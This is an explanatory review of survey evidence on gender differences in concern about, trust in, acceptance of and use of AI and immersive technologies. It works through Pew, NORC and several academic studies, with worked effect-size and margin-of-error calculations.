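# Gender differences in acceptance of and concern about AI and immersive technologies: the survey evidence

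## What the surveys ask and how a gender gap is measured

In opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), women on average say they are more worried than men, trust the technology less, and are less ready to use it. Researchers who study virtual reality headsets and similar devices report differences in the same direction. A gender gap here is the difference between women's and men's average answers to the same question. Most recent figures concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and especially chatbots such as ChatGPT.

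The measured gender gap depends a good deal on what the researchers asked. A headline that women are "warier of AI" may be based on a question about society in twenty years, about the companies that build AI, or about whether someone used a chatbot last week. Answers to these questions are not necessarily correlated.

### Six notions that are easy to confuse

The table gives one shortened question for each notion. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked US adults four of them in February 2026. It asked the question on concern in a second survey in June (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question on acceptance comes from *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025), an online study of 1,036 people in Germany about talking to a voice assistant through smart glasses.

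| Notion | Meaning | Sample question | Asked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | A stated worry that a technology will do harm, to oneself or to society | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally? | Pew Research Center |
| Perceived risk | A judgement of how likely or how serious the harms are | Will more use of AI make your personal information more secure or less secure? | Pew Research Center |
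| Trust | Willingness to rely on a system, or on those who run it, without being able to check it fully | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Pew Research Center |
| Acceptance | A favourable judgement of a technology and a stated readiness to use it or have it used | Do you agree that these glasses would be useful in your daily life? | Bozkir and Kasneci |
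| Intention | A forecast of one's own behaviour | How likely are you to use a chatbot in the next 12 months? | Pew Research Center |
| Use | What people do, as they report it or as logs record it | Do you ever use an AI chatbot, and how often? | Pew Research Center |

Concern and perceived risk are closely related, but a person can think a data leak is likely without being very concerned about it. A question about trust has to specify what is trusted. Pew asked about companies, whereas YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the same month how much they trust AI itself, and someone could reasonably answer the two questions differently. Pew asked only people who do not use chatbots whether they intend to, which matters for comparing women and men because the results leave out everyone who has already started.

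People can use a technology often and still worry about it, although use and worry are the pair most often taken for opposites. A teacher might draft lesson plans with a chatbot every morning and find it a great help, yet be convinced that it will leak her data and damage her pupils' writing. She would score high on use, acceptance and concern without contradicting herself.

Pew's February totals show that people like her are common. Of all adults, 49% said they use chatbots and 71% said AI will make their personal information less secure. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, must be in both groups. The true figure is probably much higher. In June, 37% of adults said they were equally excited and concerned. Low worry is therefore not a substitute measure for high use, and a gender gap in one is weak evidence about the other.

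### Virtual, augmented and mixed reality

Extended reality (XR) is an umbrella term for several kinds of display. Virtual reality (VR) uses a headset to surround the wearer with an entirely artificial scene, as in the game Beat Saber. Augmented reality (AR) adds digital objects to the user's view of the real scene, as in the phone game Pokémon GO. AR therefore extends reality rather than replacing it (Böhm, 2024, *A Systematic Literature Review on Technology Acceptance Research on Augmented Reality*).

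"Mixed reality" is used less consistently. Milgram and Kishino (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Mixed Reality Visual Displays*, described a continuum from a completely real environment to a completely virtual one, and used the term for everything between the two. On their definition, AR is one kind of mixed reality. Later writers have used the term as a synonym for AR, for a stronger version of AR, or for AR and VR combined, according to *Revisiting Milgram and Kishino's Reality-Virtuality Continuum* (2021). Microsoft, for instance, reserves it for systems that join the physical and the virtual, such as a game whose enemies appear on the player's own walls and adapt when the player changes rooms. The same article also argues that ordinary VR is itself mixed reality, because the wearer still feels gravity and the floor.

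Few survey respondents are likely to know any of this, so researchers have to describe the device. Bozkir and Kasneci asked some participants to imagine owning glasses that display virtual objects among their real surroundings, which they call "mixed reality", and others to imagine glasses that display fully immersive virtual spaces. Only 190 of the 1,036 participants had ever owned XR glasses, so most were judging a written description, which mentioned that the glasses can record where the wearer looks and what the wearer says. Their answers are good evidence of how people react to the idea of such glasses, but much weaker evidence of how people would feel about using them in daily life.

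### Where acceptance questionnaires come from

The statements that researchers use to measure acceptance have their origins in studies of office computing. In the late 1980s, the information-systems researcher Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model, in which people who expect a system to be useful and easy to use will intend to use it, and that intention leads to use. In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged this model with several rivals into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four drivers of acceptance: expected usefulness, expected effort, the opinion of people who matter to the user, and practical support. From the start, the theory included gender as one of the characteristics that change how strongly the drivers affect acceptance.

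UTAUT dealt with employees, whose employers often choose the software. In 2012, Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu adapted it to consumers by adding enjoyment, price and habit. Many studies of AI and headsets now use this version, UTAUT2.

Bozkir and Kasneci's study is a typical application, though they dropped the price items as irrelevant. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the three or four statements for each driver. A higher average counts as more acceptance. This mostly makes sense, but one of the habit items is a statement that the respondent would be addicted to the glasses. A worried person might well agree with it, which would raise their acceptance score.

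Alongside UTAUT2, participants completed a questionnaire on mixed reality concerns, which covers security and privacy, social effects, and trust. A high score means more worry on the first two scales but more trust on the third. Expected enjoyment, concern and intention to use need not agree. On average, participants expected the glasses to be fun (about 4.0 out of 5) but worried about security and privacy (about 3.7), and their intention to use the glasses was slightly below neutral (about 2.8).

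Scales like these give averages, while opinion polls give percentages. To compare the two kinds of result, researchers use the standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. The spread on the German study's intention scale was just under one point, so a half-point difference between women and men would have given a d of about 0.5.

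### Pew's survey of February 2026

Much of the best American evidence comes from one survey, which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults from Pew's standing panel answered questions about AI, 189 by telephone and the rest online. Since 2018, Pew has recruited panel members by writing to random addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population and inviting the adult at each address with the next birthday.

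That makes it a probability sample, meaning that every member of the population, except the few missing from the postal file, had a known chance of being drawn. The German study used Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, so nobody can calculate a given German resident's chance of being in the sample.

Of the panel members Pew selected for this survey, 87% completed it. The response rate is 3% if we also count everyone who turned Pew down at an earlier stage or later left the panel. Pew tries to correct for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party, religion and several other traits. It matches some of these traits, including age and education, separately for women and men, which helps when comparing them.

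### One question worked through

Pew Research Center asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and its report *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives the answers by gender.

| AI is advancing… | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 68% | 58% | +10 points |
| At about the right pace | 14% | 23% | −9 points |
| Too slowly | 1% | 3% | −2 points |
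| Not sure | 17% | 15% | +2 points |

The question fits best under concern, if a little loosely, since someone may call the pace too fast only because lawmakers are slow.

The percentage-point gap is one group's percentage minus the other's, here 68 − 58 = 10 points. The ratio is 68 ÷ 58, or 1.17, so women were 17% more likely than men to give this answer. Similar gaps can produce very different ratios. On the "right pace" row the gap is 9 points, but the ratio of men to women is 23 ÷ 14, or 1.64. A journalist could therefore use the same table to report that women are 17% more likely to worry or that men are 64% more likely to be content.

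The odds ratio avoids part of this problem. Odds are the share who gave an answer divided by the share who did not. The odds of saying "too quickly" are 68 ÷ 32 = 2.13 for women and 58 ÷ 42 = 1.38 for men, so the odds ratio is about 1.54. Comparing men with women on *not* saying "too quickly" gives the same odds ratio, whereas the simple ratio changes from 1.17 to 1.31. An odds ratio of 1.54 is commonly misread as meaning that women were 54% more likely to say "too quickly".

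Getting from there to d takes some assumptions. Suppose that everyone has some degree of unease about the pace of AI, that people above a certain threshold say "too quickly", and that the threshold is the same for women and men. Suppose also that unease follows a bell-shaped curve in each group, with the same spread. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio then gives the distance between the centres of the two curves, and dividing by the spread of a logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly heavy tails) puts it on the usual scale:

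d ≈ ln(1.54) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24

Two normal curves whose centres are 0.24 standard deviations apart share about 90% of their area. Using normal curves from the start gives a d of 0.27 and an overlap of 89%, so the choice of curve makes little difference.

The treatment of "not sure" answers matters more. The calculation above groups people who gave that answer with those who are content. Without them, 82% of the remaining women and 69% of the remaining men say "too quickly", which raises the gap to 13 points and d to about 0.39. Both versions are valid, so a reader comparing two surveys should check whether both offered a "not sure" option and how the researchers treated those answers.

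Chance could also have produced part of the gap. Gottfried and colleagues give a margin of error of ±2.1 points for the 2,664 women and ±2.3 for the 2,397 men at the usual 95% level, which means that if Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that distance of the true value. The margin for the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(2.1² + 2.3²), or about 3.1 points, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 13 points. (The rule of thumb in Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, to double the margin, is for two candidates in one sample, where one's gain is the other's loss.) The margin covers only random sampling error, and slanted wording or guarded answers can shift a result by more.

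### What the gap means for individuals

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium, so 0.24 is small. On the same assumptions, a randomly chosen woman would be more uneasy than a randomly chosen man about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Knowing a person's gender would not improve a guess at their answer to this question, because most women and most men say "too quickly". Guessing a person's gender from their answer would succeed 55% of the time in a group with equal numbers of women and men.

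The gap can still be important. In a country the size of the United States, ten more women in every hundred is over 13 million people. A small shift in a bell curve also has a proportionally larger effect at its edge. If only the most uneasy 5% of men felt strongly enough to campaign against AI, a d of 0.24 would imply that about 8% of women did. Politicians and companies may notice that difference long before people notice it among their own friends. The size of the gap doesn't show what causes it, however. Women and men differ on average in their jobs and in how much they have heard about AI, and either difference could explain the gap.

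Nearly all published comparisons are between people who describe themselves as women and people who describe themselves as men. In the German study, 11 participants chose "non-binary" and 4 preferred not to describe their gender. In Pew's survey, 58 of the 5,119 respondents fall into neither of the two main groups. Pew counts them in its totals for all adults but shows no separate figures for them. Groups that small would not support separate figures. Even for the 127 respondents in the same survey who had heard nothing about AI, the margin of error was ±10 points.

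## Concern about AI and the harms people expect

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, women were ten percentage points more likely than men to say that AI is advancing too quickly. Pew also asked respondents what effect they expect AI to have on themselves and on society over the next 20 years.

| Expected effect over 20 years | Positive | Negative | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
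| On them personally: women | 17% | 33% | 27% | 22% |
| On them personally: men | 29% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| On society: women | 11% | 43% | 31% | 15% |
| On society: men | 22% | 36% | 30% | 12% |

Men are about evenly split between optimism and pessimism about their own lives, and lean towards pessimism about society. Women are more pessimistic on both questions, but the gender gap is about twice as wide among positive answers (12 and 11 points) as among negative ones (6 and 7 points). Women are also more often unsure.

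Most of the gender gap in expectations about AI's effect on society comes from fewer women being enthusiastic, so "women fear AI more than men do" is a slightly misleading summary. Men are twice as likely as women to expect good effects, whereas women are only about a fifth more likely than men to expect bad ones. The standardised difference (d) is about 0.45 for positive answers and about 0.16 for negative ones. If women's opinions were simply men's opinions shifted slightly towards the negative, the two figures would match, but they still differ (0.45 and 0.22) when people who were not sure are left out. Similarly, in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 25% of men and 12% of women felt very positively about AI.

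The gap between women and men is also about the same for AI's effect on society as for its effect on the respondent's own life. On both questions, women's net score (the percentage giving a positive answer minus the percentage giving a negative one) is 18 points lower than men's. If women worried mainly that AI would hurt them in particular, we would expect a wider gap on the personal question.

### Before ChatGPT

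Women were less enthusiastic than men about AI before ChatGPT was released. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021, a year before the release. *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments*, published in August 2022, reports that 13% of women and 22% of men felt more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The gender difference remained after Pew controlled for party, education, and race and ethnicity. By August 2024 the shares had fallen to 7% of women and 15% of men, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

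The size of the gender gap in 2021 depended on the application. Among women, 43% said they would be very or somewhat concerned if computer programs could diagnose medical problems, compared with 27% of men. Women were also more likely than men to expect driverless cars to increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic (33% versus 20%), and less likely to expect a decrease (30% versus 49%).

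These judgements are five years old and were mostly about things respondents had never encountered. AI is now used in medicine, and *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. The two surveys should not be read as a trend, because one asked about concern and the other about comfort.

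### Teenagers and AI experts

The gap also appears among teenagers who have grown up with chatbots, which suggests that it may not be a leftover from a time when computing was a male hobby. *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 41% of boys and 30% of girls expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, and 35% of boys and 27% of girls expected it to have a positive effect on society. Boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and for much the same tasks.

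The margin of error is 3.3 points for the whole sample, which implies roughly 6.6 points for a gap between two halves of it. The 11-point gap is well above that margin, and the 8-point gap is only slightly above it.

Girls are nonetheless far more hopeful than women. About the same share of girls (30%) as adult men (29%) expect to benefit personally from AI, and girls are somewhat more positive than men about its effect on society. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 15% of all teenagers expect AI to affect them badly. They were less positive about society, with 31% expecting a good effect and 26% a bad one. Comparisons with adults need some caution because Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, from a different panel from the one it uses for adults. But the gap between girls and women is large enough that age clearly matters as well as gender.

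The gap could also come from unfamiliarity with the technology, in which case it would close among specialists. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Both surveys took place in the second half of 2024.

| Answer | Women, public | Men, public | Women, experts | Men, experts |
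|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 12% | 22% | 36% | 63% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 37% | 32% | 23% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 7% | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| More concerned than excited | 55% | 46% | 24% | 11% |
| AI will more likely benefit them | 18% | 31% | 64% | 81% |
| AI will more likely harm them | 45% | 41% | 23% | 12% |

The gender gap is wider among experts than among the public on every row. On the first row, which covers expecting good effects, the gap is 27 points among experts and 10 among the public. Those figures overstate the contrast, because so few members of the public expect good effects that there isn't room for a large gap in points. The standardised difference is about 0.6 for experts and 0.4 for the public. For expecting bad effects, it is about 0.4 for experts and 0.1 for the public.

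The expert survey is much weaker evidence than the public one. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list responded, and women made up 21% of those who did, or a little over 200 people. The 21 conferences on the list ranged from trade shows to meetings on ethics and fairness. If women were more common at the ethics meetings, some of the gap would reflect what people work on. Still, the survey is fairly convincing evidence that the gender difference doesn't disappear among people who work on AI. That difference is smaller than the one between experts and the public, since female experts were more positive about AI's effect on the country than men in the general public were.

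### Which harms divide women and men

None of these questions mentions a specific harm, so they can't show which harms women worry about more. In an October 2025 poll by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, interviewers read Maryland adults seven possible problems with AI and asked how concerned they were about each. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) compared the shares of women and men who chose the strongest answer, "very concerned".

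| Possible harm | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and automation replacing human jobs | 67% | 50% | +17 points |
| Effects on education, critical thinking and learning | 72% | 56% | +16 points |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 63% | 51% | +12 points |
| Facial recognition in law enforcement | 54% | 43% | +11 points |
| Fewer personal connections | 57% | 55% | +2 points |
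| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | +2 points |
| Misinformation and political propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 points |

The poll had 803 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin of error for a gap between women and men is about 7 points. The first four gaps are clearly larger than that, and the last three could easily be zero.

In the two lowest rows, more than 80% of men already gave the strongest possible answer, which limits how far ahead women could be but doesn't fully explain why the gaps are so small. The gap on jobs corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2. The same odds ratio for identity theft would put women at 90% against men's 82%, but the poll found women at 84%. This limit is an even weaker explanation for the small gap on personal connections, because more than 40% of women and of men were less than very concerned, which left plenty of room for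 a difference.

In Maryland, at least, women therefore do not worry more than men about every harm. Seven items from one state are too little evidence to explain why some harms have a gender gap and others do not. One possible distinction is between institutions using AI, as in jobs, schools, data centres and policing, and people misusing it, as in impersonation and propaganda, though loneliness doesn't fit this distinction very well.

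In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. This is the share who expect job losses, which may differ from the share who are very concerned about them.

### What people who dislike AI hold against it

The largest recent gap in overall sentiment comes from a poll of 2,000 consumers by the investment bank Morgan Stanley in late September 2026. Net sentiment, the share with a positive view of AI minus the share with a negative one, was +30 among men and −1 among women, as reported in *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026).

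The 31-point gap looks larger next to Pew's partly because it is a difference in net scores. A person who switches from positive to negative lowers one share and raises the other, so a net score counts the change twice. If everyone in the poll had taken a side, the scores would mean that about 65% of men and just under 50% of women viewed AI positively, a gap of 15 or 16 points. Navigator Research found a similar gap in its poll, where 57% of men and 41% of women viewed AI favourably.

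The surveys differ, however, in how positive men are about AI. Men in Morgan Stanley's survey are clearly in favour of it, whereas men in Pew's expect it to do society more harm than good. Morgan Stanley asked for a general impression of AI, while Pew asked for a prediction about the next 20 years.

Women's net score in the same series fell from +6 in April to −1 in this poll, while men's has stayed roughly steady. The 7-point fall may reflect a real change in women's views of AI, but with about 1,000 women in each poll, the margin of error on a change in net score could be almost 9 points. Another poll in the series would help show whether the change is real.

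Morgan Stanley also asked people with a negative view for their reasons. More women than men said they did not want a data centre near their home (44% and 36%), which is consistent with the Maryland result on data centres. Slightly more women than men complained that AI is developing without enough safeguards (57% and 54%). Roughly equal shares of women and men mentioned scams and misinformation. More men than women cited privacy (49% and 39%).

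The privacy figure is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that women worry more about everything, because the bank put this question only to people who already disliked AI, and far more women than men dislike it. Suppose again that everyone took a side, so that about 35% of men and just over 50% of women were negative. Then about 17% of all men (49% of 35%) and about 20% of all women (39% of 50%) would hold privacy against AI, so women in general would still be slightly more likely to do so. The poll does show that privacy ranks higher among the complaints of men who dislike AI than among those of women who do.

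The same arithmetic applies to scams and misinformation, where equal shares of men and women mean more women overall because the group of women is larger. The Maryland poll's near-zero gaps on similar harms are better evidence because its questions went to every respondent who had heard at least a little about AI.

### Anxiety scales

Psychologists measure worry by asking people how AI makes them feel, rather than what it will do, and turning the answers into a score for "AI anxiety". Two recent studies borrow from a 21-statement questionnaire by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, which covers unease about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its neglected social consequences and humanlike machines.

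Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, combined parts of that questionnaire with several others. They gave 63 statements to 1,151 adults in Türkiye and sorted the statements into nine scales, each running from 1 to 5. Two of the nine, confidence with technology and openness to learning about AI, are not really anxieties.

Men scored higher than women on two of the nine scales, discomfort about interacting with AI (2.91 against 2.70) and anxiety about AI replacing jobs (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on what the researchers call technoparanoia, the suspicion that AI serves surveillance and control (3.49 against 3.27), and on fear of machines turning against people (3.10 against 2.95). Women were also more eager to learn about AI. On general anxiety, the broadest scale, the averages did not differ significantly, although women scored slightly higher after the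 researchers adjusted for age, work, marriage and use of AI.

With nine comparisons, there would be a 37% probability of at least one "significant" difference at the usual threshold even if women and men were identical on every scale, assuming the scales were independent. Uğur and Dursun therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The gaps on interaction, technoparanoia and learning remained significant after the correction, each with a d of about 0.2, but the gaps on jobs and on rebellious machines did not.

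The Turkish result on jobs is therefore weak evidence against the Maryland finding, where women were 17 points more likely to be very concerned. The Turkish gap is tiny and may be chance. One of the statements behind it is also a prediction that AI will cause widespread job losses, which a person could agree with without being worried. Men's greater discomfort with using AI is a stronger exception, and it is surprising because researchers elsewhere often find women less at ease with the technology. The sample was recruited through mailing lists, social media and paper forms handed out in schools and public institutions, so it would be rash to generalise from it to Turkish men.

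### When anxiety is high

In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, the Italian psychologists Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) gave all 21 of Wang and Wang's statements to 175 women and 160 men. They found the usual gap, with women clearly more anxious about AI than men. Women averaged 4.00 and men 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Women also had less positive attitudes to AI, averaging 2.97 against men's 3.40 on a scale from 1 to 5.

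The two studies also differ on how anxiety relates to AI use. In Italy, more anxious people used AI less, whereas in Türkiye, users were more anxious than non-users. The Turkish difference in general anxiety between users and non-users (d of about 0.3) was larger than any of the gaps between women and men. Two scores called "AI anxiety" need not measure the same thing, which may explain the conflicting results. The Italian score includes nervousness about learning how AI works, which using AI might reduce, while the Turkish scale for general anxiety includes unease about AI's growing role in daily life, which using AI might increase.

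What Russo and colleagues mainly wanted to know was whether anxiety puts women and men off AI to the same degree. They fitted a model that predicts a person's attitude from gender, anxiety and the combination of the two, holding age, past use and self-rated knowledge constant. Each extra point of anxiety went with a drop of 0.27 in men's attitudes and of only 0.13 in women's. From the coefficients in the model, the gap works out as:

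women's attitude − men's attitude ≈ −0.75 + 0.15 × anxiety

Among people with low anxiety (2 out of 7), women are 0.45 points less positive about AI than men. The gap is 0.18 at the average anxiety of 3.8 and zero at 5. The researchers call anxiety a "gender differences leveler", but the gap closes because anxious men like AI much less than relaxed men do, while women's attitudes start lower and so drop less. If the pattern is real, reducing anxiety would make both women and men more positive but widen the gap between them.

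The key estimate, 0.15, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. The gap would close quickly as anxiety rises if the true value were near the top of that range, but would hardly change if it were near the bottom. A sample of 335 is large enough to show that the women in it were more anxious than the men, but testing whether the size of a gap depends on another variable usually takes several times as many people.

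The participants were also volunteers, nearly all of them Italian, with an average age of 30. They answered all the questions in one sitting, so the study can't show whether anxiety makes people like AI less or disliking AI makes them anxious about it. The "leveler" is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study, and the averages as one more sign that women's worry about AI is partly separate from their lack of enthusiasm for it. By the researchers' estimate, women were less enthusiastic than men even among the least anxious participants.

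## Trust in AI, in general and in particular roles

People can expect AI to harm society and still rely on its answers. Worry is mostly about how AI will affect the world over decades, while trust is about whether to rely on it for the task at hand. The gap between women and men may therefore be larger on one measure than on the other.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) allows a direct comparison between trust in AI in general and trust in AI in particular roles. NORC, an American research organisation, asked 1,090 US adults from its probability panel about both in November 2025.

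| Answer | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the information AI provides, some or a lot | 46% | 54% | −8 points |
| Do not trust it much | 31% | 31% | 0 |
| Do not trust it at all | 23% | 15% | +8 points |
| AI will make US society worse over the next 20 years | 59% | 49% | +10 points |

The 8-point gap in trust corresponds to a d of about 0.18, and the gap in worry to about 0.22. Women and men were equally likely to have "not much" trust, so the gap reflects more men having at least some trust and more women having none. Only 5% of all adults have strong trust. With roughly 545 women and 545 men, chance alone could move a gap by about 6 points in either direction, so the true gap in trust could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

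The worry figure is less reliable than it looks. When NORC asked the same question in August 2025, women and men answered almost identically (51% and 52% expected society to get worse). NORC interprets the November result as a shift among women. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since the two gaps average about 5 points, close to the gap Pew Research Center found on similar questions.

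Most people who trust AI's information expect AI to improve society, compared with about a quarter of those with little trust and 5% of those with none. Since 37% of all adults expect an improvement, the share among people who trust AI must be about 57%. But more than two in five of those who trust its information, or about a fifth of all adults, don't expect society to gain from it. Among people who use AI weekly, 73% trust its information and 47% think it will make society worse, so at least 20% must hold both views.

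Trust also rises with use, from 20% among people who never use AI in their personal lives to 80% among daily users. In the same survey, 67% of men and 58% of women used it at least occasionally. If women and men who use AI equally often trusted it equally, this difference in use alone would produce a trust gap of about 4 points, half the gap NORC found. But people who distrust AI are also less likely to start using it, so these figures don't establish that using AI more would bring women's trust closer to men's.

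### The Shorenstein study

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), published in October by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, is the broadest recent American study of women and AI. It combines a survey of US adults with computer browsing records, an analysis of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, and earlier research. The survey had 5,403 respondents, according to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026).

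Trust in AI was low among both women and men, and lower among women. That agrees with NORC's result. Hardly any of NORC's respondents had a lot of trust in AI's information, though half had at least some.

The researchers also looked at which emotions people associate with AI. Women were more likely to choose concern, worry and anxiety, and men were more likely to choose curiosity, optimism and excitement. In Pew's surveys, women are likewise less enthusiastic and more worried. None of the six words describes trust, however. People may be curious about a chatbot because they want to see how often it gets things wrong, or anxious because its answers are so good. Women were also more likely to say they were unsure about AI, which is not the same as distrusting it.

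In the same survey, both women and men thought that AI development and AI-generated content reflect men's needs and perspectives better than women's. This belief may help explain women's lower trust, since a woman who holds it could reasonably rely on AI less. But because men share the belief, it can explain the gap only if it affects women's trust more than men's, which seems likely but would need a separate test.

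The Shorenstein Center doesn't treat greater trust as a goal in itself. This is sensible because trust is useful only when it matches the system's reliability. A woman who trusts a chatbot less than a man does, and so checks its answer about drug doses, isn't making a mistake.

Outside the United States, women also appear to trust AI less than men do. Carnegie California (2025), part of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that its own AI survey matches global findings of this gap. A match in direction does not show that the gaps are similar in size, and a global average could include countries with no gap.

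### Driverless cars

The questions so far were about AI in general, so respondents had to decide for themselves what the AI was doing. Pew Research Center's November 2021 survey included a set of questions about driverless cars, which have one obvious job and can kill people if they make mistakes.

| Answer | Women | Men | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars are a good idea for society | 17% | 37% | 20 points | 0.58 |
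| Would want to ride in one | 27% | 46% | 19 points | 0.46 |
| Would not feel comfortable sharing the road with them | 54% | 35% | 19 points | 0.43 |
| Oppose driverless public buses | 51% | 35% | 16 points | 0.36 |

These gaps are at least twice as large as NORC's gap in trust, and they seem to reflect more than a difference in enthusiasm for new technology. The question about wanting to ride in a driverless car measures appetite for a new experience as well as trust, but the gap is just as wide on sharing the road with driverless cars, which people can be comfortable with even if they have no interest in riding in one. Women's more pessimistic forecasts of deaths and injuries also point to doubts about safety.

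The gender gap in opposition was about 10 points both for taxis and for lorries and delivery vehicles, which don't carry passengers, so it doesn't seem to depend much on whether the respondent would be on board.

The same survey asked whether it is possible to design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions in complex situations. 22% of women thought so, compared with 38% of men. Most of the difference came from uncertainty, since 46% of women were not sure, compared with 35% of men. The rest, about 32% of women and 27% of men, mostly said no. Women's lower trust in AI's judgement may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to give a definite answer.

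The obvious weakness of these figures is that they date from 2021, when very few Americans had been inside a driverless car. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and accident records can help show how safe they are. The gap between women and men may have narrowed since if it came from unfamiliarity with the cars, but it is more likely to have persisted if it came from differences in how they weigh the risk of a crash.

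### Medical diagnosis and health care

In the same 2021 survey, women were more concerned than men about computer diagnosis, with a gap of 16 points (d of about 0.39). Later research on patients and the public mostly finds a gap in the same direction. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies published between 2022 and 2024, including 15 from the United States and 8 from China.

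One study found that men trusted AI doctors more than women did, and that women preferred human doctors. In a study on orthopaedics, women, younger patients and less educated patients were less comfortable with AI-based care. A third study found that women were less positive than men about autonomous robots, even when the robots looked human. A Danish study suggests that men's greater knowledge of AI explains some of their trust.

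This scoping review maps what researchers have studied without combining their numbers, so it gives no average size for the gap. It may also make the gap look more consistent than it is, because researchers who find no difference between women and men often don't report it. The 41 studies also don't all measure the same thing. Only 20 define trust, and 28 deal with trust in the algorithm, while a few deal with trust in the clinicians who use it or the organisations behind it.

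The review also found that trust depends on what the AI is allowed to do. People trusted it more when it supported a health professional than when it replaced one. They were also more accepting of AI in dermatology and radiology than in surgery, where a mistake seems more serious. In one study, participants trusted a human expert more than AI, and AI more than a human novice. If women's lower trust is mainly a response to losing the human doctor, the gender gap should shrink when the doctor stays in charge. Nascimento and colleagues don't report a comparison that would test this.

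The gender gap nearly disappears, however, in the use of chatbots for medical advice. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 21% of men and 19% of women said they use chatbots this way, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among chatbot users, the share is about two in five for both men and women.

Women may well be less willing than men to trust AI as a doctor and still find it about as useful for a second opinion. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer or take it to a doctor, but a patient has less choice when a hospital leaves diagnosis to a computer. The comparison is imperfect, because people may consult a chatbot without believing it, simply because it is midnight and the surgery is closed.

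### AI therapists

Therapy is a good test case because either a human or a machine can deliver the same treatment through a screen. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* (Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, 2026) compared video sessions with a human therapist (teletherapy), a chatbot that exchanges text messages, and an artificial therapist that looks and speaks like a person (an avatar). The 1,629 participants, recruited through the survey website Prolific, were 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the US public.

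Participants rated each version on 17 statements adapted from the acceptance questionnaire UTAUT, on topics such as ease of use, privacy and the chance of a human connection. They were fairly positive about teletherapy with a human on a screen, which averaged 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, and slightly negative about the chatbot (2.92) and the avatar (2.81).

Men rated both the chatbot and the avatar higher than women did. The t-values (the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error) were 7.07 for the chatbot and 8.67 for the avatar, and anything beyond about 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 908 women and 676 men in the study, these correspond to differences of about 0.36 and 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d), or roughly 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

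The paper states that men were *less* accepting of teletherapy than women, but the statistics it reports, t = 0.09 and p < 0.001, contradict each other. A t of 0.09 would mean that women and men gave practically the same ratings, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 93% of the time. A p below 0.001 would require a t of at least 3.3, which would mean women were more accepting by a d of at least 0.17.

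One of the two numbers must be a misprint, and the text suggests that the probability is more likely to be correct. In either case, men are not more accepting than women of therapy through a screen, and are more accepting only when the therapist is artificial. This is better evidence that the machine's role matters than a comparison between separate surveys, because the same people answered the same statements about all three versions of therapy.

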